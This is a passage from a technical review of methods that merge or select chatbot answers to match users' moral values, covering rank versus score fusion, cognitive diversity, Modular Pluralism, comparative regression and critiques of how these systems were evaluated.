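Averaging scores picks the claim about honest students, because its 0.90 on fairness outweighs two narrow losses. Averaging ranks picks the advice to talk to the friend, because a rank shows only which claim scored higher, so a lead of 0.60 on fairness counts the same as a lead of 0.05 on care.

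In their August paper, Wu and colleagues use figure skating to illustrate the case for ranks. Two judges give a skater a perfect 10, and a third, whom they describe as manipulating the result, gives a 7. The skater comes last of eight on total score but second on total rank, because ranking limits the effect of one extreme score. With moral claims, however, a score that stands out may be the most useful one, since some questions are mostly about fairness. Whether to discard the size of the gaps between scores depends on how much one trusts the classifier.

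Evidence from other tasks doesn't settle whether combining ranks or combining scores works better. Hsu, Shapiro and Taksa (2002), in *Methods of data fusion in information retrieval*, showed analytically and in simulation that combining ranks beats combining scores "under certain conditions". Roginek, Xu and Hsu (2026), in *InFusionLayer*, an open-source fusion tool, found the opposite when they combined five models that recognize mechanical parts. They attributed this partly to how their software handles tied ranks.

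### Cognitive diversity

Both papers on moral claims attribute the success of rank averaging to *cognitive diversity*, a measure of how much two scoring systems differ. It starts from the *rank-score function*, which gives the score that a system assigns at each rank:

$$f_A(i) = s_A\left(r_A^{-1}(i)\right)$$

where $r_A^{-1}(i)$ is the claim that system $A$ puts in place $i$. In the exam example, $f$ for care runs 0.60, 0.55, 0.10, and for fairness 0.90, 0.30, 0.10. Cognitive diversity is the typical gap between two such lists over $n$ claims:

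$$CD(A,B) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_A(i)-f_B(i)\right)^2}$$

The March paper divides by $n-1$. The August paper and Roginek and colleagues divide by $n$, which still works when there is only one claim. A system's *diversity strength* is its average cognitive diversity with the other systems:

$$DS(A_j) = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i \neq j} CD(A_j, A_i)$$

The published method first rescales each system's scores to run from 0 to 1. The exam example skips this step to keep the arithmetic short. Cognitive diversity is then 0.09 between care and loyalty, 0.23 between care and fairness, and 0.25 between loyalty and fairness. This gives a diversity strength of 0.16 for care, 0.17 for loyalty and 0.24 for fairness.

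Cognitive diversity measures how differently two systems spread their scores, not whether they disagree about the claims. The rank-score function records the score at each rank but not which claim received it. If the care system scores three claims 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the authority system scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the two systems rank the claims in opposite order, but their rank-score functions are identical and their cognitive diversity is zero. Two systems that agree on the order but spread their scores differently would count as diverse.

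VAS-CFA also has weighted versions of both averages, which use diversity strength as the weight:

$$s_w(d) = \frac{\sum_j DS(A_j)\, s_{A_j}(d)}{\sum_j DS(A_j)} \qquad\qquad r_w(d) = \frac{\sum_j r_{A_j}(d)/DS(A_j)}{\sum_j 1/DS(A_j)}$$

The most diverse system counts most in the weighted score but least in the weighted rank. In the exam example, fairness has 42% of the weight when the method averages scores and 25% when it averages ranks. Wu and colleagues don't explain why they inverted the weights for ranks. They may have done so because low ranks are good, but a smaller weight only reduces a system's influence on the average. The choice made little difference on the test data, where weighting by diversity changed ROUGE-L by only 0.0004 for scores and 0.0001 for ranks.

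### Choosing with the revised answer in hand

Any two or more of the five systems can form a combination, which gives 26 combinations (ten pairs, ten groups of three, five of four and one of all five). The sum in the March paper starts at groups of one, which would give 31. In August, Wu and colleagues give the correct formula, $2^5 - 5 - 1 = 26$.

Each combination can rank a different claim first. According to Wu and colleagues, VAS-CFA chooses among the 26 candidates by comparing them with the annotator's revised answer and keeping the best one. It does this separately for plain and weighted averages of scores and of ranks, which leaves four claims per question. A language model then rewrites the selected claim as an answer to the user's question, with instructions to preserve its moral content.

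This is oracle selection, so VAS-CFA as described can't run outside a test, and its scores are at best an upper limit on what the 26 combinations could achieve.

The inflation could easily be as large as the reported gain. Suppose that the 26 combinations rank five different claims first, and that the claims' BERTScores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the five would then score about 0.023 above their average, even if the ranking were no better than random. VAS-CFA's lead over the best single agent is 0.019.

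Oracle selection also weakens the comparison between averaging scores and averaging ranks. If averaging ranks puts a wider variety of claims at the top, it gives the oracle more to choose from and will score better for that reason alone.

The team could easily have fixed this by finding the best combination on the corpus's validation samples and applying it unchanged to every test question.

### The scores

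The March paper compares VAS-CFA with the five agents, with a plain merger of their five whole answers, and with IBM's systems:

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Authority agent | 0.0925 | 0.8569 |
| Care agent | 0.0821 | 0.8533 |
| Fairness agent | 0.1249 | 0.8628 |
| Loyalty agent | 0.1376 | 0.8663 |
| Sanctity agent | 0.1343 | 0.8653 |
| VAS-CFA, average score | 0.1594 | 0.8831 |
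| VAS-CFA, weighted score | 0.1598 | 0.8832 |
| VAS-CFA, average rank | 0.1691 | 0.8847 |
| VAS-CFA, weighted rank | 0.1692 | 0.8849 |
| Plain merging | 0.1318 | 0.8654 |
| IBM's CVA-GS | 0.1120 | 0.8728 |
| IBM's CVA-GS-DYN | 0.1450 | 0.8754 |

On ROUGE-L, plain merging did worse than showing everyone the loyalty agent's answer, and CVA-GS did worse than three of the five agents. IBM's dynamic variant beat the best agent, but only by 0.007.

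All twelve systems fall within 0.032 of each other on BERTScore. The two measures also rank CVA-GS differently, and on BERTScore it scores above every individual agent. Since neither measure reliably detects whether two answers reach the same verdict, this difference probably reflects wording or length.

VAS-CFA writes its answer from one claim, while the agents answer in full. This brevity may also have raised its ROUGE-L score, as it may have for IBM's aggregator. Against a ten-word reference, a ten-word answer with two words in common scores $2 \times 2/(10+10)$, or 0.20, while a forty-word answer with four words in common scores $2 \times 4/(10+40)$, or 0.16.

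The comparison with IBM's systems is also uneven, because Dognin and colleagues gave their aggregator a moral profile and the agents' answers, whereas VAS-CFA used the same reference text that the measures score answers against.

### How much comes from being brief

The August paper contains a better test of where the gain comes from. Its system, MCF-CVA, works with pairs of claims, and Wu and colleagues removed its parts one at a time and recorded the BERTScore:

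| Version | One pair of claims | Two pairs of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.9098 | 0.8936 |
| Without the final rewriting | 0.9075 | 0.8916 |
| Pairs picked at random | 0.8827 | 0.8701 |
| Whole answers merged, with no splitting or ranking | 0.8621 | n/a |

A random pair of claims had a BERTScore of 0.8827, 0.016 above the best single agent and only 0.002 below VAS-CFA, which had the revised answer to guide its choice. The comparison is imperfect because a pair contains more than a single claim, but it suggests that most of VAS-CFA's lead came from splitting the answers into claims and showing very little of the text, before any ranking.

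Adding a second pair lowered the score by 0.013 for random pairs and 0.016 for chosen ones. The researchers suggest that the revised answers are too short to need more claims. A user facing a hard decision might well want more than two sentences, but the extra ones would lower the system's score.

### A version that ranks without the revised answer

MCF-CVA (Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion for Contextual Value Alignment) also changes how the system chooses claims. It scores every pair of claims and builds 104 combined scoring systems, four for each of the 26 groups. It keeps the five with the highest diversity strength, combines those in the same way, and repeats until the highest diversity strength drops below 0.05 or it has done six rounds. For nearly half of the 11,375 test questions, it stopped after two rounds. It then averages the ranks from the last five scoring systems, and GPT-4.1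 nano rewrites the top pair as an answer.

No step in this description needs the revised answer, so the procedure could run in a real chatbot. If the reported scores come from this procedure, the 0.027 gap between the full system and a random pair is the best evidence so far that ranking claims helps, because both start from the same pool, get the same rewriting and differ only in the choice. On most test questions, the final answer also beat whichever agent had come closest to the revised answer on that question. That is a demanding baseline, though it again consists of longer texts. Multi-agent debate, in which the agents read and revise each other's answers over two rounds, scored only 0.8698.

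The team may not have computed these scores the way they describe. For a question that stopped at the fifth round, they report a final score of 0.8659, but their breakdown gives this as the score of the *best* combinations in that round, which use two or three systems. The procedure they describe would average all five. If the overall figure of 0.9098 also comes from best combinations, the results still include oracle selection.

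The ranking may also favour claims for reasons that have little to do with morals. The paper works through one question, which asks how bad things would be if the world had never begun recycling in the 1990s. The five agents' answers yield 14 claims, and so 91 pairs. The chosen pair is the care agent's claim that pollution would be much higher and the fairness agent's claim that recycling conserves the environment by reusing materials. The revised answer follows the pair closely: "There could be a lot of pollution. Recycling helps conserve the environment." It leaves out the fairness agent's claim that the costs of pollution would fall more unfairly, the only one of that agent's three claims that is plainly about fairness. It also leaves out claims about collective responsibility and respect for nature, so what remains is close to a plain statement of fact.

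Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture value alignment and call human evaluation essential. Neither of their papers reports any.

### No place for the user's profile

VAS-CFA and MCF-CVA choose answers in the same way regardless of the user's morals. The fusion weights come from diversity strength, which depends only on how the classifier spreads its scores. IBM's aggregator, by contrast, receives a profile. The August paper lists "dynamic weighting of moral foundations" as future work, to adapt the system to new cultures and situations.

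Using a profile would take one small change, because the classifier has already scored every claim on every value. The system could weight those scores by the user's profile and show the claim with the highest total.

In the exam example, a user with weights of 0.5 for care, 0.9 for loyalty and 0 for fairness would get the advice to talk to the friend first (scores of 0.75 against 0.68). With the loyalty and fairness weights swapped, the user would get the claim about honest students (1.09 against 0.57). Researchers could then swap users' profiles as a test, which neither paper does.

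The classifier would need to change first. It scores what a claim is about, so a user who values loyalty above everything could be shown a claim that loyalty doesn't matter in this case. The corpus's annotators recorded whether each chatbot reply agreed with the rule they had written, and a classifier trained on both that judgement and the rule could learn which side a claim takes.

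## Answers from models of different communities

VAS-CFA and MCF-CVA rank claims in the same way for every user. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can take a named value or social group as input and answer from that standpoint. Six small models, each trained on the writing of a different political community, comment on the question, and a large model uses the comments to answer. In the original tests, the comments helped a weak large model a great deal and a stronger one much less. When other researchers tried the system on health questions in 2025, most of the large models they tested did better without the comments.

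### Six community models

All six community models are copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, each trained further on a different collection of mostly American texts. Each collection is left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning and comes from either news or social media. The training is next-token prediction, with no moral labels or reward model. A copy trained on right-leaning news picks up its topics, vocabulary and house style as well as its opinions.

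The large model receives the comments as ordinary text in its prompt and, unlike IBM's aggregator, isn't trained for the job, so it can be a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain. If the pool represents a community poorly, a developer can train one more small model and add it. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on texts about Asian or African culture, the system's answers moved 5.2% and 6.7% closer, respectively, to survey results from countries in those regions. They estimate that six small models add about 10% to the computing needed to run a large model with 405 billion parameters.

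### One question in three modes

The system has three modes, based on a scheme that Taylor Sorensen and others proposed earlier in 2024. In *Overton pluralism*, it gives the range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public accepts at a given time. In *steerable pluralism*, it answers faithfully from one requested standpoint. In *distributional pluralism*, it gives each answer as often as a real population does.

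The table summarizes six comments that Feng and colleagues print about taking down 4chan, an anonymous forum known for harassment and conspiracy theories. The right-hand column gives invented figures for how likely the large model might be to say "yes, close it" after reading each comment alone.

| Comment | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1. The owners of a private site decide what stays on it | 0.3 |
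| 2. It spreads false rumours but offers free speech, so there is a real debate | 0.5 |
| 3. Closing a public forum would violate free speech | 0.1 |
| 4. The internet might be safer, but users could move somewhere more hidden | 0.4 |
| 5. Its hate speech makes action by police and companies worthwhile | 0.7 |
| 6. The authorities should decide by established legal procedures | 0.6 |

In Overton mode, the large model gets all six comments and an instruction to use them in commenting on the situation. The published answer describes closure as a positive step against harmful content, then raises free speech, the discretion of private platforms and the risk of a backfire, without reaching a verdict. This mode fuses the comments to achieve breadth.

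In steerable mode, the request includes an attribute $a$, which can be a value or a group. The large model reads the question $q$ and the comments $m_1$ to $m_6$, picks the comment that best reflects $a$, and answers from it:

$$m^* = \text{select}(m_1, \ldots, m_6 \mid q, a) \qquad\qquad \text{answer} = \text{LLM}(q \mid m^*, a)$$

The model should pick comment 3 and argue against closure if the attribute is freedom of speech, or pick comment 5 and argue for action if it is protection from harassment. Here the large model selects using its own judgement, whereas Adams and colleagues choose by comparing value scores with a target.

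In distributional mode, the large model answers once per comment, and the system averages the six sets of probabilities $d_i$ using population weights $w_i$ that sum to 1:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i d_i$$

With equal weights, the invented figures give "yes" a probability of 43%. If the communities behind comments 5 and 6 count double, it rises to 49%. Both percentages are estimates of how a population divides, not advice for an individual.

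Steerable mode is therefore the relevant one for fitting an answer to a user's morals. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the three goals need separate evidence, and that a steerable system has to be faithful to the requested standpoint, not just change its output when the request changes.

### Steering by a named value

The main steerable test uses Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that pairs short descriptions of actions with relevant values, rights and duties. For example, it pairs stealing food to feed orphans with the right to life and wellbeing. The system must classify the value as supporting the action, opposing it, or either. Feng and colleagues tested 21,840 pairs and also reported results for the two-way choice that remains without the "either" cases.

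They compared the system with three baselines. The plain model answers directly. The prompted model is instructed to comment on the situation with respect to the value. In the *router* baseline, the large model reads descriptions of the six community models, sends the question to the one that seems most suitable, and uses that model's comment to answer. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for chat-tuned models. "ChatGPT" is GPT-3.5 Turbo, and newer models have long since superseded both it and Llama 2.

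| System | Llama-2-13B, two-way | Llama-2-13B, three-way | ChatGPT, two-way | ChatGPT, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34.3 | 21.0 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| Prompted | 39.9 | 27.9 | 85.1 | 65.9 |
| Router | 54.7 | 35.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 |
| Modular Pluralism | 71.2 | 52.2 | 85.5 | 73.0 |

Llama-2-13B's rise of 37 points on the two-way task started from 34.3%, which is worse than guessing. The plain model's balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on "support" pairs and "oppose" pairs, was 51.5%, which suggests that it gave nearly the same label every time. Modular Pluralism raised balanced accuracy to 74.4%, a real gain of 23 points, though for a model that could barely do the task on its own.

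The comments raised ChatGPT's two-way score by 1.5 points over the plain model and by 0.4 over the prompted one. The 0.4-point gain amounts to fewer than 90 answers, even if all 21,840 pairs counted. The small models' comments probably added little because a stronger model can already identify which side a value takes.

The three-way gain is larger, at 7.1 points over prompting, and most of it must come from how the model handles the "either" option. Several of the 4chan comments set out both sides of the question. Reading such a comment may help a model recognize an open case, but this doesn't require knowing what a particular community believes.

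ChatGPT scored 15 points lower on the two-way task with the router's comment than with no comment, so a badly chosen comment can be worse than none. The router picks a community before its model's comment is available, while steerable mode chooses from all six comments. Steerable mode scored 16.5 points higher, which is decent evidence that choosing among finished comments helps. Feng and colleagues don't report a run with comments from six untuned copies of Mistral, so it is unclear whether the community training mattered or whether any six comments would have been enough.

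### Steering by a social group

OpinionQA tests whether a system can match the opinions of a group, rather than a set of values. It consists of questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers broken down by party, ideology, religion, race, education, income, region and sex. The system tries to answer as a member of a given group would, and scores a point if it picks that group's most common answer.

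| System | Llama-2-13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44.8% | 53.1% |
| Prompted | 45.6% | 48.9% |
| Router | 40.3% | 46.0% |
| Modular Pluralism | 50.8% | 56.4% |

The gain over the best baseline is 5.2 points for Llama and 3.3 for ChatGPT. It is largest for political party, the attribute closest to what the community models learned from. This variation is better evidence that the community training helps, because a generic extra draft should improve results about equally for every attribute.

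A high score here would still be weak evidence that a system suits any one user. Suppose that 40% of a group choose answer A, 35% choose B and 25% choose C. A system that always gives A for the group gets a perfect score but is wrong for 60% of its members. Treating a user as a typical member of their party also replaces the user's own moral preferences with a guess based on demographics.

People judged only the Overton answers, so no one was asked whether a steerable answer matched their own morals. Five annotators compared 100 pairs of responses and chose the one in each pair that better reflected a range of values. Their agreement was moderate (0.47, where 1 is perfect). With ChatGPT as the large model, Modular Pluralism had a win rate 45.8% higher than its strongest rival, prompting, in these comparisons, and 16.5% higher when GPT-4 judged 600 pairs.

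### Tests with newer models

The most direct challenge comes from Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, a benchmark of health questions on which people disagree, such as vaccination, abortion and end-of-life care. They ran Modular Pluralism with the original community models and eight large models. These are the steerable results on questions about values, again for chat-tuned versions:

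| Large model | Plain | Prompted | Router | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 19.8% | 27.6% | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.7% | 68.2% | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.1% | 72.0% | 50.0% | 58.2% |
| ChatGPT | 65.6% | 69.8% | 44.9% | 47.0% |

The comments raised the scores of only the three Llama 2 models and lowered those of the other five by 6 to 26 points. With the comments, all eight scored between 34% and 58%, which suggests that capable models follow weak comments.

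Shetty and colleagues attribute the poor results to the community models' limited health knowledge. That can't easily explain the whole reversal, because the comments raised ChatGPT's three-way score by 13 points in the original test but lowered it by 19 here. Differences in how the two teams ran the system may also have mattered. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a steerable score of 34.5% for Modular Pluralism with Llama-2-13B on the original datasets. Feng and colleagues had found 52.2% on Value Kaleidoscope and 50.8% on OpinionQA.

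The Overton results on health also went the other way. The six comments together covered 48% of the relevant values, but the large models' summaries covered only 15% to 25%. Part of the gap comes from the measure, which checks answers sentence by sentence and so favours longer texts. Some of the loss is probably real, since Feng and colleagues found that only about half of the comments were reflected in the final answer. Fusion also dropped content when ComVas lost the care agent's warning.

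The health study also ran a test close to the missing control. Shetty and colleagues replaced the six community models with untuned Mistral models that played roles such as patient or community health worker. GPT-4o chose six roles for each question. Comments from six roles covered 44% of the values, and comments from ten roles covered 49%. Role instructions did almost as well as training on a community's texts, at much lower cost.

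Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, found that a single model can do the steerable task well without helpers. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step before answering, it scored 76.5% on the three-way Value Kaleidoscope task, compared with 73.0% for ChatGPT with six helpers. They also trained Llama 3 8B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. It reached 81.1%, compared with 63.3% for the same model inside Modular Pluralism.

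The comparison is a little unfair to Modular Pluralism, because training on Value Kaleidoscope's labels also teaches a model how the annotators chose them. Modular Pluralism needs no labels, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gives it an advantage on new kinds of question. No such labels exist for an individual user's open-ended moral questions, so the trained model's lead might not carry over.

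Zheng and colleagues built a system that picks values relevant to the question from a list of 31. It writes a draft for each value while adding a direction for that value to the model's internal activations. They found that steerable accuracy depended mainly on how faithfully the chosen draft expressed the value, and much less on combining several drafts. If that is right, a model that can write one faithful answer on request doesn't need a pool of candidates.

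Modular Pluralism did better in distributional mode. Shetty and colleagues tested it on health polls from different countries, and for seven of the eight chat-tuned models it came closer to the real spread of answers than the plain model did. Chat tuning tends to make a model put nearly all its probability on one option, while a population's answers are rarely so concentrated. Averaging over six comments spreads the probability out, which alone may explain some of the improvement.

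### Whose weights, and which values

Serving one user requires a different way of combining answers than representing a population does. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes *moral aggregation*, which weighs the considerations that bear on a decision, from *social aggregation*, which combines the judgements of different people. The designers of a system that merges several answers may not have decided which kind it performs.

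Their example is a moderation system that must decide whether to remove the wartime photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child. It considers three things:

| Option | Protecting the child | Public access | Historical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the photo | for | neutral | against |
| Keep the photo | against | for | for |

The same facts lead to different decisions depending on the rule for weighing them. Counting the points in favour supports keeping the photo, by two to one. Putting the child's protection first means removing it. If any objection can veto an option, neither keeping nor removing the photo is allowed.

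Baum and Slavkovik argue that asking many people and following the result only moves the moral choice somewhere less visible. Someone still has to decide who counts, how to record their views and which rule combines them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the sum of people's expressed preferences need not match what is good for them overall.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of aggregation methods can violate even the weak Pareto principle, which says that if everyone ranks one option above another, the combined ranking should too. This can happen when the method ignores the context of each judgement. The problem is related to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data.

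Setting the weights $w_i$ in distributional mode is a moral choice. Feng and colleagues suggest that the weights could be based on the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents, but by default they weight the six communities equally. Right-leaning social media then counts as much as centrist news, regardless of their audience sizes.

An individual user doesn't need other people's votes. Baum and Slavkovik give the case of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their phone to block it. Averaging many users' preferences to decide what that phone shows would override the owner's judgement. The economist Amartya Sen used the name *liberalism* for a related principle, that some decisions belong to the individual whatever the group prefers. He also proved that no rule can always satisfy this principle together with some other reasonable requirements, so the designer of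 a shared system may have to give one of them up.

Steerable mode leaves the decision to the user, but it doesn't weigh the user's values against each other. Someone who cares about both free speech and protection from harassment can ask about 4chan twice, once for each value, and get two opposite answers. If they asked for both at once, the large model would decide how much each matters. A moral profile would supply those weights, but Modular Pluralism doesn't accept one as input.

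### One verdict from several models

Other work combines models' judgements to remove disagreement. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, took 42,501 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and had several models score each one from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable) under five moral theories, including utilitarianism and deontology. A statistical procedure estimated the consensus and each model's reliability together, giving more weight to reliable models. When a model diverged from the consensus on a theory, the researchers retrained its internal representation of the theory's name. For Llama-2-13B on deontology, this raised agreement with the consensus from 37.7 to 59.0 out of 100.

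The method doesn't take a user's preferences into account, and Yuan and colleagues say that they aim for coherence, not correctness. It estimates a model's reliability from how closely its scores match the emerging consensus, so a model that consistently expresses a minority moral view can look unreliable, even though it may be the best choice for a user who holds that view. The method also needs some initial agreement among the models. When the researchers tried it on four Llama models that agreed little with one another, the adjustment moved the weakest one further from the consensus.

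## Scoring each answer on moral values and picking the closest

Modular Pluralism steers an answer by one value at a time. *Few-shot comparative regression* accepts a target level for each of six values at once. Adams and colleagues at the software company Kitware presented it at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics. A language model rates every candidate answer on every value, and the method picks the candidate whose ratings are closest to the targets. In the team's test on moral questions, the best version picked the right answer 59% of the time, compared with about half the time for a random pick.

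### How the ratings work

The model rates one value at a time. Its prompt contains the question, all the candidate answers, a definition of the value and five scored examples. For care, the definition is protecting others from harm and promoting well-being through kindness. Scores run from 0 (a strong lack of care) to 100, with 50 as neutral. The model writes one sentence of reasoning before each score.

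The examples come from a separate set of 296 labelled questions. Software picks the five that most resemble the new question while covering every level of the scale. In one example, someone asks whether to threaten their husband with a break-up unless he makes friends. The answer "I think you should just say we're going to break up" scores 17 on care, and the answer that suggests a serious conversation scores 67.

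Once the answers are rated, the method picks one using the distance rule from the first section of this report. The rating model isn't given the target, so its own biases are less likely to affect the choice. If a second user asks the same question, the system can reuse the ratings and only has to redo the arithmetic with the new target.

The first set of ratings is slow because each value needs its own prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one graphics card, Adams and colleagues needed 221 seconds per question for six values and five repeated ratings. Putting the target profile in the prompt and asking the same model to choose took 11 seconds. Few chatbot users ask the same question about the same candidate answers, so reusing ratings would mainly help a user who wants to try several profiles.

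### Turning the corpus into a test

The team built its test from the Moral Integrity Corpus, using the 2,325 questions that had at least two different chatbot replies. Each reply's labels come from its three annotators' rules of thumb. For a given value, a rule counts +1 if it involves the value and the reply agrees with it, −1 if it involves the value and the reply disagrees, and 0 otherwise. If $s$ is the sum over the three annotators, the reply's label is

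$$\frac{s+3}{6}$$

which gives seven levels: 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. The final test has 336 questions, enough for at least eight examples of each level of each value.

This label reflects how many annotators wrote a rule about a value, not how strongly the reply upholds or violates it. A mildly unkind reply gets 0 for care if all three annotators wrote a care rule, while a cruel one gets 0.33 if only one did. The labels also ignore the annotators' ratings of how serious it is to break each rule.

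The labels also don't show when a reply follows one rule and breaks another for the same moral value. In the corpus's marijuana example, the reply breaks one care rule and follows another, so the two cancel to 0.5, the same label as a reply that has nothing to do with care. Adams and colleagues present this cancelling as a way to make the labels more accurate, but on moral questions the conflict may be the most important thing about a reply.

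### The break-up question

In one published example, the question is whether it is better to end a relationship amicably or to burn all your bridges. Reply A is "It is better to break-up amicably and try to be friends", and reply B is "I'm going to go with burn all bridges".

All three annotators of reply A wrote a care rule that the reply follows. One of them also linked the rule to loyalty and another to liberty. All three annotators of reply B wrote a rule about care and loyalty that the reply breaks, and one added fairness. The formula turns these into labels:

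| Value | A: part amicably | B: burn all bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Liberty | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Loyalty | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Authority | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sanctity | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the published sample prompt, answer A is rated 83 for care and answer B is rated 0, which become 0.83 and 0 after rescaling. Suppose a user's target covers only care. With a high target of 1, A is 0.17 away and B is 1 away, so the system shows A. With a low target of 0, A is 0.83 away and B matches exactly, so the system shows B, which tells the user to burn all bridges. Both choices match the labels, so the test counts them as correct.

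With two candidates and one value, the seven target levels matter less than they seem to. The system picks whichever candidate is on the target's side of the midpoint between the two scores, here 0.415. Targets of 0, 0.17 and 0.33 all return B, and the other four return A. For several values, the comparison is

$$d_A^2 - d_B^2 = \sum_i (A_i - B_i)(A_i + B_i - 2c_i)$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two candidates' scores on value $i$ and $c_i$ is the target. A wins if the sum is negative. A value on which the candidates score the same drops out, as authority and sanctity should here.

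Reply A scores at least as high as reply B on all six values, so this question involves no trade-off between them. The profile matters only because some targets are set lower on care or loyalty. Other questions do involve a trade-off. For example, care may conflict with authority on whether the use of force is justified in the interest of national security. Adams and colleagues don't report how many of the 336 questions are of each kind. If most resemble the break-up question, the test mainly measures whether a system can tell a kinder answer from a harsher one and return either on request.

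### How often the method picks the right answer

For each target, the right answer is the one whose labels are closest to it. The team tried all 117,649 possible six-value targets, and also a random sample of 60 targets that covered between one and six values. It ran the same experiment on HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2 measures quality and style, not morals. These are the scores on the sampled targets, with five samples per question:

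| Method | Morals, Llama 3B | Morals, Llama 70B | Quality, Llama 3B | Quality, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the prompt | 55.1% | 54.8% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Few-shot comparative regression | 58.1% | 58.9% | 59.0% | 68.4% |

On morals, the method beat prompting by 3 to 4 points and random selection by about 8 or 9. Models that chose without seeing any target did about as well as random selection. *Kaleido*, a model released with the Value Kaleidoscope dataset that estimates whether a value supports or opposes a statement, did only slightly better than random selection.

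The right answer changes with the target while the candidates stay the same, so a system that ignores the target does little better than random selection. Most of the gain over random selection therefore came from using the profile. The results for IBM's aggregator and VAS-CFA could not establish this.

The size of the gain is less certain than Adams and colleagues suggest. They call the differences between methods statistically significant because the standard error across all targets is below 0.1. But every target uses the same 336 questions, so adding targets doesn't show how much the result would change with different questions. On a single target, chance alone would move a score near 50% by about 2.7 points.

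The larger Llama model gained 9.4 points on quality but only 0.8 on morals, which suggests that noisy moral labels limit the scores. Ziems and colleagues measured how well people could name the moral foundations that an annotator had attached to a rule. People's F1 scores, where 100 is perfect, were 57 for care, 35 for fairness and 31 for sanctity. A small classifier trained on the corpus scored higher (75, 60 and 41), so the labels follow a pattern that people don't easily recognize. No one has measured how often a careful human would pick the "right" answer in this test, so it is unclear how close 59% is to the best possible score.

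### Which parts of the method help

The team also tested simpler versions of its method on all the moral targets, with one rating per answer and no random sampling:

| Version | Llama 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer rated alone, no examples | 53.1% | 54.6% |
| Answers side by side, no examples | 53.2% | 55.8% |
| Answers side by side, five examples | 55.1% | 56.2% |

Rating answers side by side helped Mistral by 1.2 points and Llama hardly at all. It also saves time, since the model needs one run per value instead of a separate run for each answer on each value. The examples helped Llama more, by 1.9 points.

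Adding five solved questions as examples didn't help when the target was in the prompt. Llama went from 50.1% to 49.4% and Mistral from 54.1% to 53.7%. Examples probably help with rating because they show how the corpus's scale works, for instance that one agreeing care rule scores 67. That helps match the corpus's labels, but it may not bring the ratings closer to what a user means by care.

Adding values to the target made both approaches less accurate. Prompting got much worse with all six moral values, and on HelpSteer2 it did no better than random selection with all five attributes. Few-shot comparative regression stayed above random throughout. Rating errors may be one reason. In the formula for two candidates, sanctity should drop out if both answers have the same true level of it, but small rating errors will make their scores differ and push the choice toward one of them. Each added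 value is another place where such errors can affect the choice.

### What averaging repeated ratings can fix

The best results come from averaging five ratings of each answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Averaging helps because single ratings are unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when 12 models rated the same answers ten times at that temperature, at least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent score. If ratings of one answer have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of five has a standard deviation of $15/\sqrt{5}$, or about 6.7.

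Sampling also helped prompting, where the system takes a majority vote over five choices. On the moral questions, it raised Llama 3B from 50.1% to 55.1%, more than the 3-point gap between prompting and comparative regression. Five choices may still be too few. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, and a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time. The models were judging overall quality, and moral ratings could be more or less stable.

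Averaging repeated scores can't fix an error the model makes every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models each rated the quality of 300 answers three times. One model gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers and the other for 92%, but their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters (0.28 and 0.34). Llama 3 8B also scored answers 23 points too high on average.

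An error like that matters more for distance than for a weighted sum. Suppose two answers have true care levels of 0.33 and 0.67, and a user's target is 0.67. If the model rates both 0.23 too high, at 0.56 and 0.90, the system wrongly picks the first because its score is closer to the target. A weighted sum would still favour the second, since adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change their order. The scored examples may help partly by correcting such shifts.

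Rating answers side by side can also bias the rater towards whichever answer comes first. In Yagubyan's test, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of the questions. Changing the order of the candidates between the five ratings would be an easy way to average out this bias, but Adams and colleagues don't describe doing so.

### The models' built-in leanings

When the models chose without a target, their choices matched the *high* target (every value at 1) more often than the *low* target (every value at 0). Reward models favored the high target more strongly. This is unsurprising, because developers train both kinds of model to prefer kind and fair answers.

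Prompting doesn't fully overcome the leaning, and it was notably less accurate on the low target. Few-shot comparative regression and Kaleido were about equally accurate on both targets. Asking a model how caring an answer is seems to work better here than asking it to choose an uncaring one.

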